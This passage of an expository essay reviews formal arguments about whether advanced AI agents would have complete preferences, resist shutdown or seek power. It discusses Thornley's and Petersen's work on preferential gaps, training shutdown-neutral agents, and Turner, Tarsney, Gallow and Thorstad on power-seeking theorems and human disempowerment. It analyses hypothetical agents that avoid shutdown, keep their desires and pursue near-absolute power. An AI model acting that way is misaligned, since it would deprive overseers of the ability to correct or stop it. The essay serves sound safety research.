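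One commenter found the rule hard to believe. If A is a banana, A− is a slightly worse banana, and B is an apple, the rule requires someone with no preference between apples and bananas to take the banana now, merely because they might later choose the worse banana over the apple. A tiny risk of getting the worse banana could reasonably break an exact tie between apples and bananas, but this person has a preferential gap, not a tie.

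Thornley also points out that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. To predict that advanced agents will have complete preferences, someone would have to show that such agents never let past options affect their choices. But agents have a good reason to let past options affect their choices, because following the policy protects them from this kind of loss without requiring them to act against their preferences.

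The assumption that the agent knows its future offers is more vulnerable. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a gamble that will probably pay $100, loses, and is then offered $49. The policy as stated forbids it to take the $49 or to leave with nothing, because both are worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley accepted this objection and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since it turned the option down.

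An agent with foresight may also pay to avoid extra options. For example, an agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C. If it chooses C over A, a trader can charge it a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, leaving it with A but two pennies poorer. An agent that foresees these offers takes A at once, and would even pay a penny to do so, since losing one penny is better than losing two. Yet if no further trades were on offer, it might choose C. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but it isn't a dominated strategy, because the agent never ends up with something worse than another available outcome. He has also said he is now less convinced that predictions about advanced AI can assume that it knows what it will be offered.

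### Petersen's formal version

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned the idea into a set of theorems. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it will never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The egg owner without a policy is unexploitable because it could always refuse a sure loss, but it is not opportunistic because it might accept one.

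Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In the egg example, it may swap and then keep the album, or keep the egg and the dollar, but it may not choose the plan that ends with the egg alone.

An agent that follows this rule is opportunistic when it knows what its choices lead to. The result also holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen doesn't need that condition if the agent works backwards from its later choices. The theorems require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, which is weaker than transitivity but still excludes the fruit trader.

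Petersen's theorems establish the countermodel more firmly than Thornley's original argument does, since they cover long sequences of choices and many kinds of uncertainty. They don't show that anyone will build such an agent, or that its preferential gaps will last.

### Trammelling

An agent that remembers what it has turned down has fewer options over time. Once it has chosen A over B, for example, it must refuse B− in favour of A, even though it has no preference between the two. After enough choices, it might act exactly like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling. Thornley agrees that a wide enough variety of past choices would have this effect, but says it might take a very long time or never happen.

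Petersen's answer depends on whether the agent foresaw its options. If it did, it chose a whole plan at the start, and its later choices only carry out that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay when it set off.

Some trammelling can occur if unexpected options appear. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, expecting no more offers, and is then offered A−. It has to refuse, even though it has a preferential gap between A− and B. Petersen proves a limit on this effect, assuming transitivity and no chance events. If the outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class and none in different classes, its choice stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For example, eggs with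 various sums of money might form one class, and albums with various sums another. The agent learns to refuse the eggs and albums that come with less money, but it never has to rank the best egg against the best album.

Wentworth objected in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a plan when someone switches it on, and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences. If one plan leaves its shutdown button unpressed and the other gets the button pressed, the agent will pick one and work to carry it out, and neither would satisfy someone who wants a controllable system.

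Petersen agrees that the rule alone doesn't make an agent safe to switch off. Thornley's shutdown proposal adds conditions, which require that the agent not want to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. These conditions depend on preferential gaps, and Petersen's result shows only that an agent can keep such gaps without sure losses. When replying to Wentworth, Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that satisfied all the conditions would behave.

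Another commenter argued the point further with a sweetened offer. Suppose the agent has A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+, which is better than A. Petersen's rule allows it to finish with A+ or B but not with A, so it always makes the first swap. If A and A+ are futures with the button unpressed and B is a future with the button pressed, the agent reliably does something that affects the button. Petersen replied that the agent still has no reason to favour A+ over B. That is true, but it doesn't remove the commenter's worry that an agent may cross a preferential gap whenever a later swap would give it something better than it started with.

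### Whether completing its preferences would benefit the agent

Wentworth once believed that incomplete preferences were harmless, but in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that an agent with preferential gaps would do better by its own standards if it filled them in.

In their example, two people called John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
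|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would gain if each gave up his veto to the right extent.

Suppose that on 60 evenings John and David have mushroom pizza and can swap it only for anchovy, while on 90 evenings they have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. With both vetoes, they eat 60 mushroom pizzas and 90 anchovy ones. Now suppose John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 2/3, decided by a single draw in advance. On average, they then eat 90 anchovy pizzas and 60 pepperoni ones. Replacing mushroom with pepperoni raises each person's expected total utility by 60. Wentworth and Lorell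 conclude that a system with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones.

Thornley replies in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the veto rule causes the loss. The pair considers only the next swap and refuses it unless the new topping is better for both. He proposes a different rule, called Caprice, under which the agent compares whole sequences of trades, discards any whose result is worse than that of another available sequence, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If the agent has mushroom and can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom.

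He then poses a dilemma. If the agent foresees its offers, Caprice already secures the gain, and completing its preferences adds nothing. If it doesn't foresee them, it never learns what it missed, so it feels no pressure to change. That leaves the case in which a far-sighted designer or training process shapes a short-sighted agent. Thornley grants that completing the agent's preferences can help there, but only if some offers are likelier than others. Suppose the agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time B would have led to A+, and half the time A would have led to B+. It then misses an improvement with probability

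0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Making it always choose A, or always choose B, gains nothing.

Wentworth answered that a far-sighted agent may still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the agent has A and can swap it for B, after which there is a 50% chance that it can swap B for A+. A commenter argued that keeping A must be a mistake, because swapping and then accepting A+ if possible leads either to something better than A or to something that isn't worse.

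Thornley rejects the general principle behind this argument, because it would give the agent circular preferences. Suppose a fair coin decides the result of each gamble, and the agent has a gap between every kind of A and every kind of B. The principle then requires all of these preferences:

- B over a gamble between B− and A+
- that gamble over A
- A over a gamble between A− and B+
- that gamble over B

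Each preference follows because one side of the coin gives a better outcome and the other gives an outcome that the agent can't compare. Together the preferences form a cycle, so an agent with incomplete preferences has good reason to reject the principle.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) defends a weaker requirement. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the boxes' actual contents. But the left box offers the same chance of each prize, plus a dollar, so the paper argues that the agent must prefer it. This requirement doesn't oblige the agent to give up A in Thornley's case, because keeping A guarantees an outcome at least as good as A, while swapping gives only a 50% chance of one. The requirement therefore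 limits how an agent with incomplete preferences may choose between gambles, but doesn't force its preferences to be complete.

Thornley concedes a different weakness, which is that an agent may have no incentive to preserve the gaps in its preferences, even if it has no incentive to complete them. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to keep that preference, since losing it would lead to choices it now disprefers. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to keep the gap. If it came to prefer x, it would choose x, and it has no objection to that now. Thornley has considered training agents to preserve their current preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that alone.

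Another commenter claims more modestly that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could build an equally capable agent with complete preferences, and that it would often be simpler. This may be true, and it would matter if training tends to produce simple agents. But it doesn't show that capable agents *must* have complete preferences, which is the conclusion of the coherence argument.

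### Bales on exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument from sure losses to expected utility and also concluded that it fails, though mostly for other reasons. He notes that nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of some terrible outcome. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss, though the trade may look foolish.

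Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid every possible money pump. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, their three-person board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards survive despite this, presumably because rivals seldom exploit it or because voting has other benefits. Money pumps are also only one way to take advantage of someone, and a fraudster can cheat a perfectly consistent agent by lying to it. Consistency also requires computation.

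Bales is less convinced than Thornley that the money pump argument for completeness fails. He suspects that it succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI will behave, though he doesn't argue this in detail. He expects competition and training to push AI systems some way towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often or where others are likely to exploit them. This is a sensible repair of the original argument. Bales predicts a tendency whose strength depends on its benefits and drawbacks, so an agent that follows Thornley's policy doesn't refute his claim.

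### Building agents with preferential gaps

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to make AI systems that people can switch off. An agent with complete preferences will generally care, at least a little, about how long it runs. An agent with a gap between shorter and longer runs could refuse to give up resources to secure either, even if one were slightly better than before.

Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues try to train such agents, with preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents collect coins on small grids and can make the game last longer by stepping on a button. Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length, and usefulness, which compares the agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. If an agent can collect at most three coins in a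 short game and six in a long one, collecting three in the short game scores as high on usefulness as collecting six in the long one.

If the reward function only counted coins, agents would learn to prolong the game. Cullen and colleagues instead use one that encourages agents to vary the game's length while collecting as many coins as possible within each length. The resulting behavior shows the same pattern as the sweetening test, because the agent prefers an extra coin in a game of a given length but doesn't change its choice of length to get one.

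A perfectly neutral agent with two possible lengths will still press the button half the time if it gives up nothing by doing so. The safety benefit depends on what the agent does when pressing means giving something up, and on whether behavior learned on a small grid carries over to systems that make long plans in the world.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Each option combines a task with an instruction to shut down or not, and the robot can defer to the human. Preferences about tasks must be independent of preferences about shutdown, so that an attractive task can't change the robot's preference about being shut down. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, which violates continuity. The design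 deliberately gives up two of the four axioms, completeness and continuity. According to the coherence argument, such violations are defects that a capable agent would remove.

### How this agent can fail to maximise utility

Shah showed that every policy maximises some utility function, and this includes the policy of Thornley's agent. The result is consistent with the fact that no utility function fits the agent's preferences, because the two claims concern different outcomes.

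Thornley fixes the outcomes in advance as A, A− and B, and no utility function over these three fits the agent's preferences.

In Shah's construction, outcomes include what the agent did and what it turned down. "The egg alone, after giving up the egg with the dollar" is then a different outcome from "the egg alone, when no better egg was on offer". We can assign a utility of 0 to the first, and 1 to the second and to every other history that the agent's policy allows. Under this description, the agent maximises expected utility without any change in its behaviour.

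A critic of Thornley's post argued that decision theory is only about behaviour, so an agent whose behaviour fits some utility function is a maximiser whatever happens inside it. Thornley replied that the coherence argument is meant to predict which agents will change their behaviour. It can't predict this for an agent like the fruit trader until someone specifies whether its preferences are about the goods or about sequences of trades.

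Whether premise 1 holds depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are fixed, the premise is a real claim about behaviour, and Thornley's agent is a counterexample. If outcomes can be whole histories, Thornley's agent counts as a maximiser, but so does the twitching robot, so the conclusion can't be used to predict behaviour. A defender of the premise also needs fixed outcomes to say that anyone has suffered a sure loss.

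Even with fixed outcomes, a single run may not reveal a preferential gap. Suppose an agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+. Thornley took this as a sign of incomplete preferences. A commenter pointed out that an agent that likes A best could do the same if it knew it would get A back, since a maximiser need not take the shortest route. Several choices from different menus are better evidence. An agent with a gap might take B from a menu of A, A+ and B, and A+ from a menu of A+, B and B+. A utility function that explains the first choice must rank B at least as high as A+. Since B+ is better than B, it must also rank B+ above A+, so the agent should never take A+ from the second menu. Running copies of a program can therefore expose a preferential gap, as well as circular preferences.

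## Models in which power-seeking does not follow

Whether Thornley's agent maximises utility depends on what counts as an outcome. The last step of the argument, from having a goal to being dangerous, also depends on this. People usually defend that step with instrumental convergence, the thesis that means such as survival and power serve most goals. Because the thesis is about most goals, no single agent can refute it. A countermodel has to be a population of agents in which power-seeking is no more common than its opposite, and anyone building one must first decide how to count goals.

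*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) counts reward functions by relabelling states. Shah, who came up with the twitching robot, co-wrote the paper. Its theorem is consistent with his example because the theorem assumes that rewards depend on the state of the world, whereas the robot's utility depends on its own actions.

### Counting goals by relabelling them

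The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which the next state depends only on the present state, the agent's action and perhaps chance. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects each time it visits that state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

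A relabelled version of a reward function rearranges the same rewards among the states. If three states are worth 3, 2 and 1, there are six versions, including the original.

Suppose an agent in state s can take action a or action a′. Let F(a) be the set of futures open to it after a, where a future records how often the agent visits each state. F(a) contains a copy of F(a′) if some swap φ, which exchanges pairs of states, turns every future in F(a′) into one in F(a):

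φ(F(a′)) ⊆ F(a).

Suppose also that a and a′ are the only ways from s into the states that lie behind them. Then for every reward function R and every γ,

number of versions of R that favour a ≥ number of versions of R that favour a′.

A version favours one of the two actions if that action is optimal and the other is not.

The proof pairs each version that favours a′ with one that favours a. Swapping the rewards according to φ turns the first into the second, because it moves the attractive future to the other side. Repeating the swap restores the original, so no two versions share a partner. Therefore, at least as many versions favour a as favour a′.

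"Most" is weaker in this theorem than in ordinary speech because it allows a tie. It also counts every version equally, although Turner and colleagues note that some versions may be more likely than others in practice.

Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown concerns very patient agents, which care only about their average reward over an endless run. Suppose such an agent can stay for ever in a dead state or in either of two living states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these states. The dead state gets the 3 in two of them, so the other four favour staying alive. Any three different numbers give the same result. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can die at once or go on to thousands of other situations, so they conclude that most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of these functions resemble the game's score.

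Their theorem guarantees a share of only one half. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this guarantee in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by using several swaps. In a small world with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay, at least three-quarters of the versions favour avoiding shutdown. They suggest that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

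### A powerful option that few agents choose

Turner and colleagues also define power. The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over some distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the total reward from following the best policy from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

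The fact that one state gives more power than another does not imply that most agents will move to it. Shah and Vanessa Kosoy saw this, and Turner presented a countermodel in an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. A school-leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and also allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because it leaves all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two-thirds of school-leavers want a college career, and they have no reason to go to trade school first.

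Turner and colleagues later analyzed an environment in which gaining power is a detour of this kind. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one state has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the best of three draws, and the other has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the best of two. But moving to the more powerful state is optimal with probability only 1/3.

The argument is missing the premise that the agent can reach the powerful state without a detour. Turner softened his earlier claims because of this example. The published theorem predicts where patient agents tend to end up, but not how they get there. It predicts an action only at a fork where two branches lead to entirely separate sets of destinations.

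### What the utility function ranges over

All these rewards are assigned to states, and an example shows how much that matters. An agent first chooses to live or die, then makes two button presses, each left or right. While it is alive, each press lights the lamp on that side and puts out the other. If it is dead, it still presses the buttons, but they no longer affect the lamps, which stay dark.

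Now give every outcome a utility drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so that each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The chance that living is best depends on what an outcome is:

| What counts as an outcome | Outcomes after "live" | Outcomes after "die" | Chance that living is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of observations | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| The final state (left lamp lit, right lamp lit, or dead) | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
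| The whole history of actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row. In the last row, a dead agent that presses left twice has a different history from one that presses right twice, although both see only darkness. Every living history therefore has a dead counterpart. With ten presses instead of two, the chance that living is best rises to 1,024/1,025 for observations, but it stays at 2/3 for final states and 1/2 for whole histories.

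Turner found the same pattern with an agent that changes the pixels of an image. He rates the tendency to stay alive as strong for utilities over observation histories, moderate for rewards on states and nonexistent for utilities over action-observation histories. Even the moderate tendency can be large, since with 16 living final states and one dead one, staying alive would be optimal for 16/17 of reward functions. He writes that optimal behaviour for a typical utility function over action-observation histories will look like random twitching.

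He concludes from this that an agent's coherence is some evidence that it will prefer to stay alive and keep its options open if its preferences are over observations or states of the world, but is no evidence about what it will do if they are over action-observation histories. The agents in the last row are all coherent, and they show no tendency towards survival. The missing premise is that agents care about outcomes in the world and not about their own actions, which the coherence argument also lacked.

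An agent that chooses to live with a probability of 1/2 does not have a lasting aim to survive. If it had to choose between living and dying ten times in a row, the probability that it would choose to live every time would be 1/1,024.

The last row depends on how histories are counted. If death ended the history, "die" would lead to one history instead of four, and living would again be best with a probability of 4/5. If a display showed the agent which button it had just pressed, even after death, the figure in the first row would fall to 1/2. A commenter in the forum discussion of the theorem similarly pointed out that adding a log of past actions to each state can give every state the same power. None of these changes affects what the agent can do to anything else, so a defender of instrumental convergence needs a reason to think that agents' utilities will not depend on such records.

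### Rewards that depend on features

In practice, people reward features, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored, rather than choosing a separate reward for each state. Relabelling such a reward function may produce one that nobody would write, so Turner later asked what happens if only the weights on the features can change places.

The tendency can become stronger. In one of his grids, two final squares lie to the left and three to the right. The two on the left contain triangles, while the shapes on the right include circles and stars. The original theorem guarantees that at least half of the versions favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape, the guarantee rises to two-thirds, because two of the three shapes are on the right.

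The majority favouring one side can also disappear. Suppose going right leads to the squares (1, 0) and (1, 1), going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates. An agent with two positive weights goes right, and an agent with two negative weights goes left. Exchanging either agent's weights doesn't change its direction, so relabelling gives no majority for either side across all reward functions.

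Turner discusses a strategy game with the same structure. An agent with a negative weight on every resource learns to throw its resources away, and reassigning those weights among the resources doesn't change this. If at least one weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource. Most people who build such agents will want them to gather something, so the countermodel is an edge case for ordinary strategy games. But the argument for power-seeking then depends on what people reward, which the symmetry of the game doesn't determine.

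### Where the theorem applies

One forum critic complained that readers need about twenty definitions to understand what the theorems prove, and that Turner's informal summaries made the theorems sound more widely applicable than they are. The critic's problem cases include random environments, environments with cycles, and states from which the agent can take a reversible action.

The critic writes that the theorems generally don't apply to random environments, while Turner and colleagues write that they do. Formally the paper is right, since nothing in the theorems requires a deterministic environment. But a copy of a set of futures has to match every probability exactly. If one action kills the agent at once with a probability of 0.7515746, and that number appears nowhere among the results of the other action, no exchange of states can turn one set of futures into a copy of the other.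 Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy. Real probabilities are usually irregular, so the critic is right about most practical cases.

Cycles cause less trouble, and even the paper's main example contains them, because the agent can alternate between two states for ever. The critic identifies a narrower problem, which arises when only the less powerful action leads to a cycle of a particular length. Suppose that going left leads to a loop between two states, while going right leads to ten states, and a patient agent can stay in any of them. The theorem does not apply, because exchanging states can't turn a loop into a single state. The conclusion still holds, because going right is best whenever one of the ten states on the right has the highest reward, which happens in at least 10 of every 12 versions.

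Reversible actions are a more serious limit. If an agent can step into a room and come straight back, it can still reach everything it could reach before. The branches for entering and staying out then overlap, so the choice is not a fork. Much ordinary movement is reversible in this way. The paper's conditions exclude many such cases, and the paper warns that inferring actions from destinations requires care.

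The result about shutdown largely holds despite this objection. It requires a shutdown state that the agent can reach with certainty but can never leave, and at least one other state where the agent could stay. The agent's other actions can all be reversible. For example, a Pac-Man player who can move back and forth freely still has a reason, under most reward functions, to avoid being eaten.

None of the critic's cases disproves the theorem, because each fails to meet at least one of the theorem's conditions. They do refute the looser claim that the theorem covers nearly every environment. The paper's conclusion is more modest and states that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

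### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces Turner's states and rewards with a tree of choices and chance events. Each path through the tree ends in one of at least three outcomes, and each strategy produces a lottery over these outcomes. Each position in the tree therefore gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, and a wider set means more power.

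Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility. Its utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities, and has no chance of making all outcomes equally good. He proves four results about such an agent's choice between two positions:

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries and some more | More likely than not |
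| A set that extends beyond the other's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some more | At least as likely as the other position |
| A set that extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | More likely than not |

Tarsney's countermodel shows that the third row does not guarantee a strict majority. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down allows a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers a copy of that lottery and one more. But compared with going up, both lotteries only move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. Agents that prefer outcome 1 therefore go up, agents that prefer outcome 2 go down, and the two kinds are equally common.

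The first two rows lend some support to the usual examples of instrumental convergence. An agent that stays alive can often do nothing and get the same lottery that its death would have produced, so survival removes no lotteries from its options. Free information removes none either, because the agent can ignore it. An agent may even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position. But Tarsney admits that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither choice's set of possibilities contains the other's.

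He proves that no complete ranking of positions, by power or by anything else, can predict which way random agents lean in every such choice. The proof needs only one decision. With three outcomes, the agent can either

- remove one outcome of its choice and face a 1/2 chance of each of the other two, or
- boost one outcome of its choice to a probability of 3/5 and face a 1/5 chance of each of the others.

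Two agents value these options differently:

| Agent | Utilities of the three outcomes | Value of removing | Value of boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants the power to promote the one good outcome. Tarsney's assumptions allow a population in which nearly all agents are easily pleased, and also one in which nearly all are hard to please. A ranking that puts either option first is therefore wrong about one of these populations, and ranking the options equally is wrong about both.

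An assumption about how agents get their utilities would restore the prediction in this example, but no measure of power would. With the utilities rescaled so that the worst outcome is 0, the middle one is m and the best is 1, removing the worst outcome is worth (1 + m)/2 and boosting the best is worth (3 + m)/5. The agent therefore prefers removing if m is greater than 1/3. If the three utilities were drawn independently and uniformly before rescaling, m is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so two-thirds of agents choose to remove the worst outcome.

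This limit does not apply to absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty gets a utility of 1 in both rows of the table, and no expected utility maximiser can do better. Near-absolute power is worth almost as much. Suppose it gives the agent's chosen outcome a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each. The hard-to-please agent values this at 0.98, far above the 3/5 it gets from boosting. The easily pleased agent values it at 0.99 but turns it down, because removing the bad outcome gives it 1.

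Tarsney makes the same qualification in general terms, arguing that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they have very good prospects without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to be informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but it may reveal little about systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

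### Three biases under random desires

Tarsney sets aside agents with preferences about their own actions, but Dmitri Gallow includes them in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who can care about anything, including which choice she makes, and he draws her desires at random. Every possible world is equally likely to please her, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the others. If she has just two acts to choose from and no later decisions, she is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases in more complicated choices.

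Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of random numbers over many worlds, so it stays close to the middle, whereas a sure thing is more often very good or very bad. Suppose she can choose one sure thing or either of two gambles, each spread over so many worlds that its expected utility hardly varies. The sure thing is best about half the time, and each gamble is best about a quarter of the time.

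She also tends to keep her present desires. In one example, she will later choose between a and b, and changing her desires now would make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she likes better of two worlds, "a with my old desires" and "b with my old desires". If she changes them, she gets "a with my new desires". When all three worlds are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

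The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If ten prizes come up on ten successive days, and taking one ends the game, the first prize is the best only one time in ten, so Sia waits with probability 9/10. Turner's agents with utilities over whole histories showed no such bias because they went on pressing buttons after death, whereas Sia makes no more choices once she takes a prize.

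An option that leaves an agent with more choices can also be more dangerous. Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are random. She can take a safe option that ends the game with her alive, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same offer again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing has more choices after it. This is a countermodel to the step from "agents tend to keep their options open" to "agents tend to protect themselves". That step requires the premise that the branch with more choices is also the safer one.

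Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or self-improvement. If Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent AI, improved her own mind, she might even leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what her improved self will choose. He also warns that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

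This is consistent with Tarsney's results on power, because Tarsney compares positions that an agent can just choose, while Gallow asks what an agent would do to get into a better position. A better position, like the money in Thorstad's bank, can be useful to an agent and still not be worth what it takes to get it.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, divides instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength:

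- Goal realisation: certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument that AI threatens humanity's existence requires that an AI would disempower humanity, not just that it would find power useful. For Tarsney's hard-to-please agent, near-absolute power raises expected utility from 0.60 to 0.98, a gain of 0.38. Suppose the agent can get this power only by disempowering humanity, and that it counts doing so as a utility loss of h. It will disempower humanity if h is less than 0.38 but not if h is more, though the power is useful to it in both cases.

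Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a theorem of this kind in 2015. In their model, an agent takes the resources from a region of the universe if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose from changes within the region. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, since it leaves open how much an AI system would care about the region where people live. In his 2026 paper, he describes two kinds of agent for which h would be too small to matter. One gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, and the other values something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh any harm to people. He doubts that ordinary errors in training would produce either.

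The 2024 paper raises five challenges to power-seeking theorems, but only the one about durability rests squarely on a countermodel. Thorstad asks whether engineers could easily remove the threat, and replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has five states and the outside world has two, a patient agent with random rewards enters Dreamland with probability 5/7. Most agents therefore end up in harmless states even though Turner's conditions hold.

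Thorstad then poses a dilemma. If defenders accept the result, engineers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would find all those states equally dull, he thinks they have given up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive. But Turner's work on features lets defenders give that reply and keep counting, provided they can justify counting only features of the outside world. If the reward depends only on what happens there, all of Dreamland counts as one outcome and the outside world still has two, so the agent stays out of Dreamland with probability 2/3.

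Another challenge is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. This is mainly a demand for further argument, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own example contains a small countermodel. Their agent moves energy between regions that have different weights in its utility function. It drains the region with people in it if that region has the lowest weight, but moves resources in if the designers give it the highest. This refutes the claim that such an agent always takes resources from people. The paper's broader point, that the agent won't leave people alone, still stands, because even then the agent rearranges their region to suit its own preferences, which may differ from those people's.

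In the challenge he calls amorality, Thorstad also mostly asks for an argument, here that a superintelligent system would lack the moral understanding or motivation to hold back. But one of his illustrations, which the 2026 paper develops into a separate objection, is a countermodel to the inference from "most versions of an agent's values favour an act" to "the agent will probably do it". A man can help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values the results at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the relabelled versions of his values favour a crime, yet he helps her. The inference also needs the premise that the agent could easily have had one of the other versions. Thorstad thinks this premise is false of most people, and that nobody has shown it to be true of AI systems trained on large amounts of human knowledge.

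The other two challenges identify missing steps in the argument but contain no countermodel. The first is that the theorems establish the wrong premise. Turner and colleagues argue that agents will avoid shutdown and keep their options open, but they only conjecture that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense. The second is that the models describe an agent intelligent enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for a basic theory of reinforcement learning to capture. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals, most of which would call for power. Thorstad replies that this conjecture also needs a separate argument. Turner now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the agent trained on it.

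The defenders' best reply is that relabelling describes what people know about a system's goals before they have successfully shaped them, not an existing mind. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to specify good rewards, but answer that it may be hard to find ones that do not favour harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that if most goals favour power, and nobody can verify a system's goals before releasing it, then nobody should be extremely confident that the system won't seek power. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. His result about near-absolute power is also a reason to think that power-seeking is more likely to be catastrophic, because an agent that could gain near-absolute power would have little reason to settle for a moderate amount.

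That reply still needs a premise about conflict. In Tarsney's sense, several agents can have power over the same thing at once. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. How often AI systems would want things that people can't accept depends on how training goes wrong. If training leaves a system's values close to those its designers intended, h stays large and Thorstad's doubts are justified. If it scatters values as widely as relabelling does, a system is as likely to rank human disempowerment first as last.

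## Countermodels to counting, proxy and impossibility arguments

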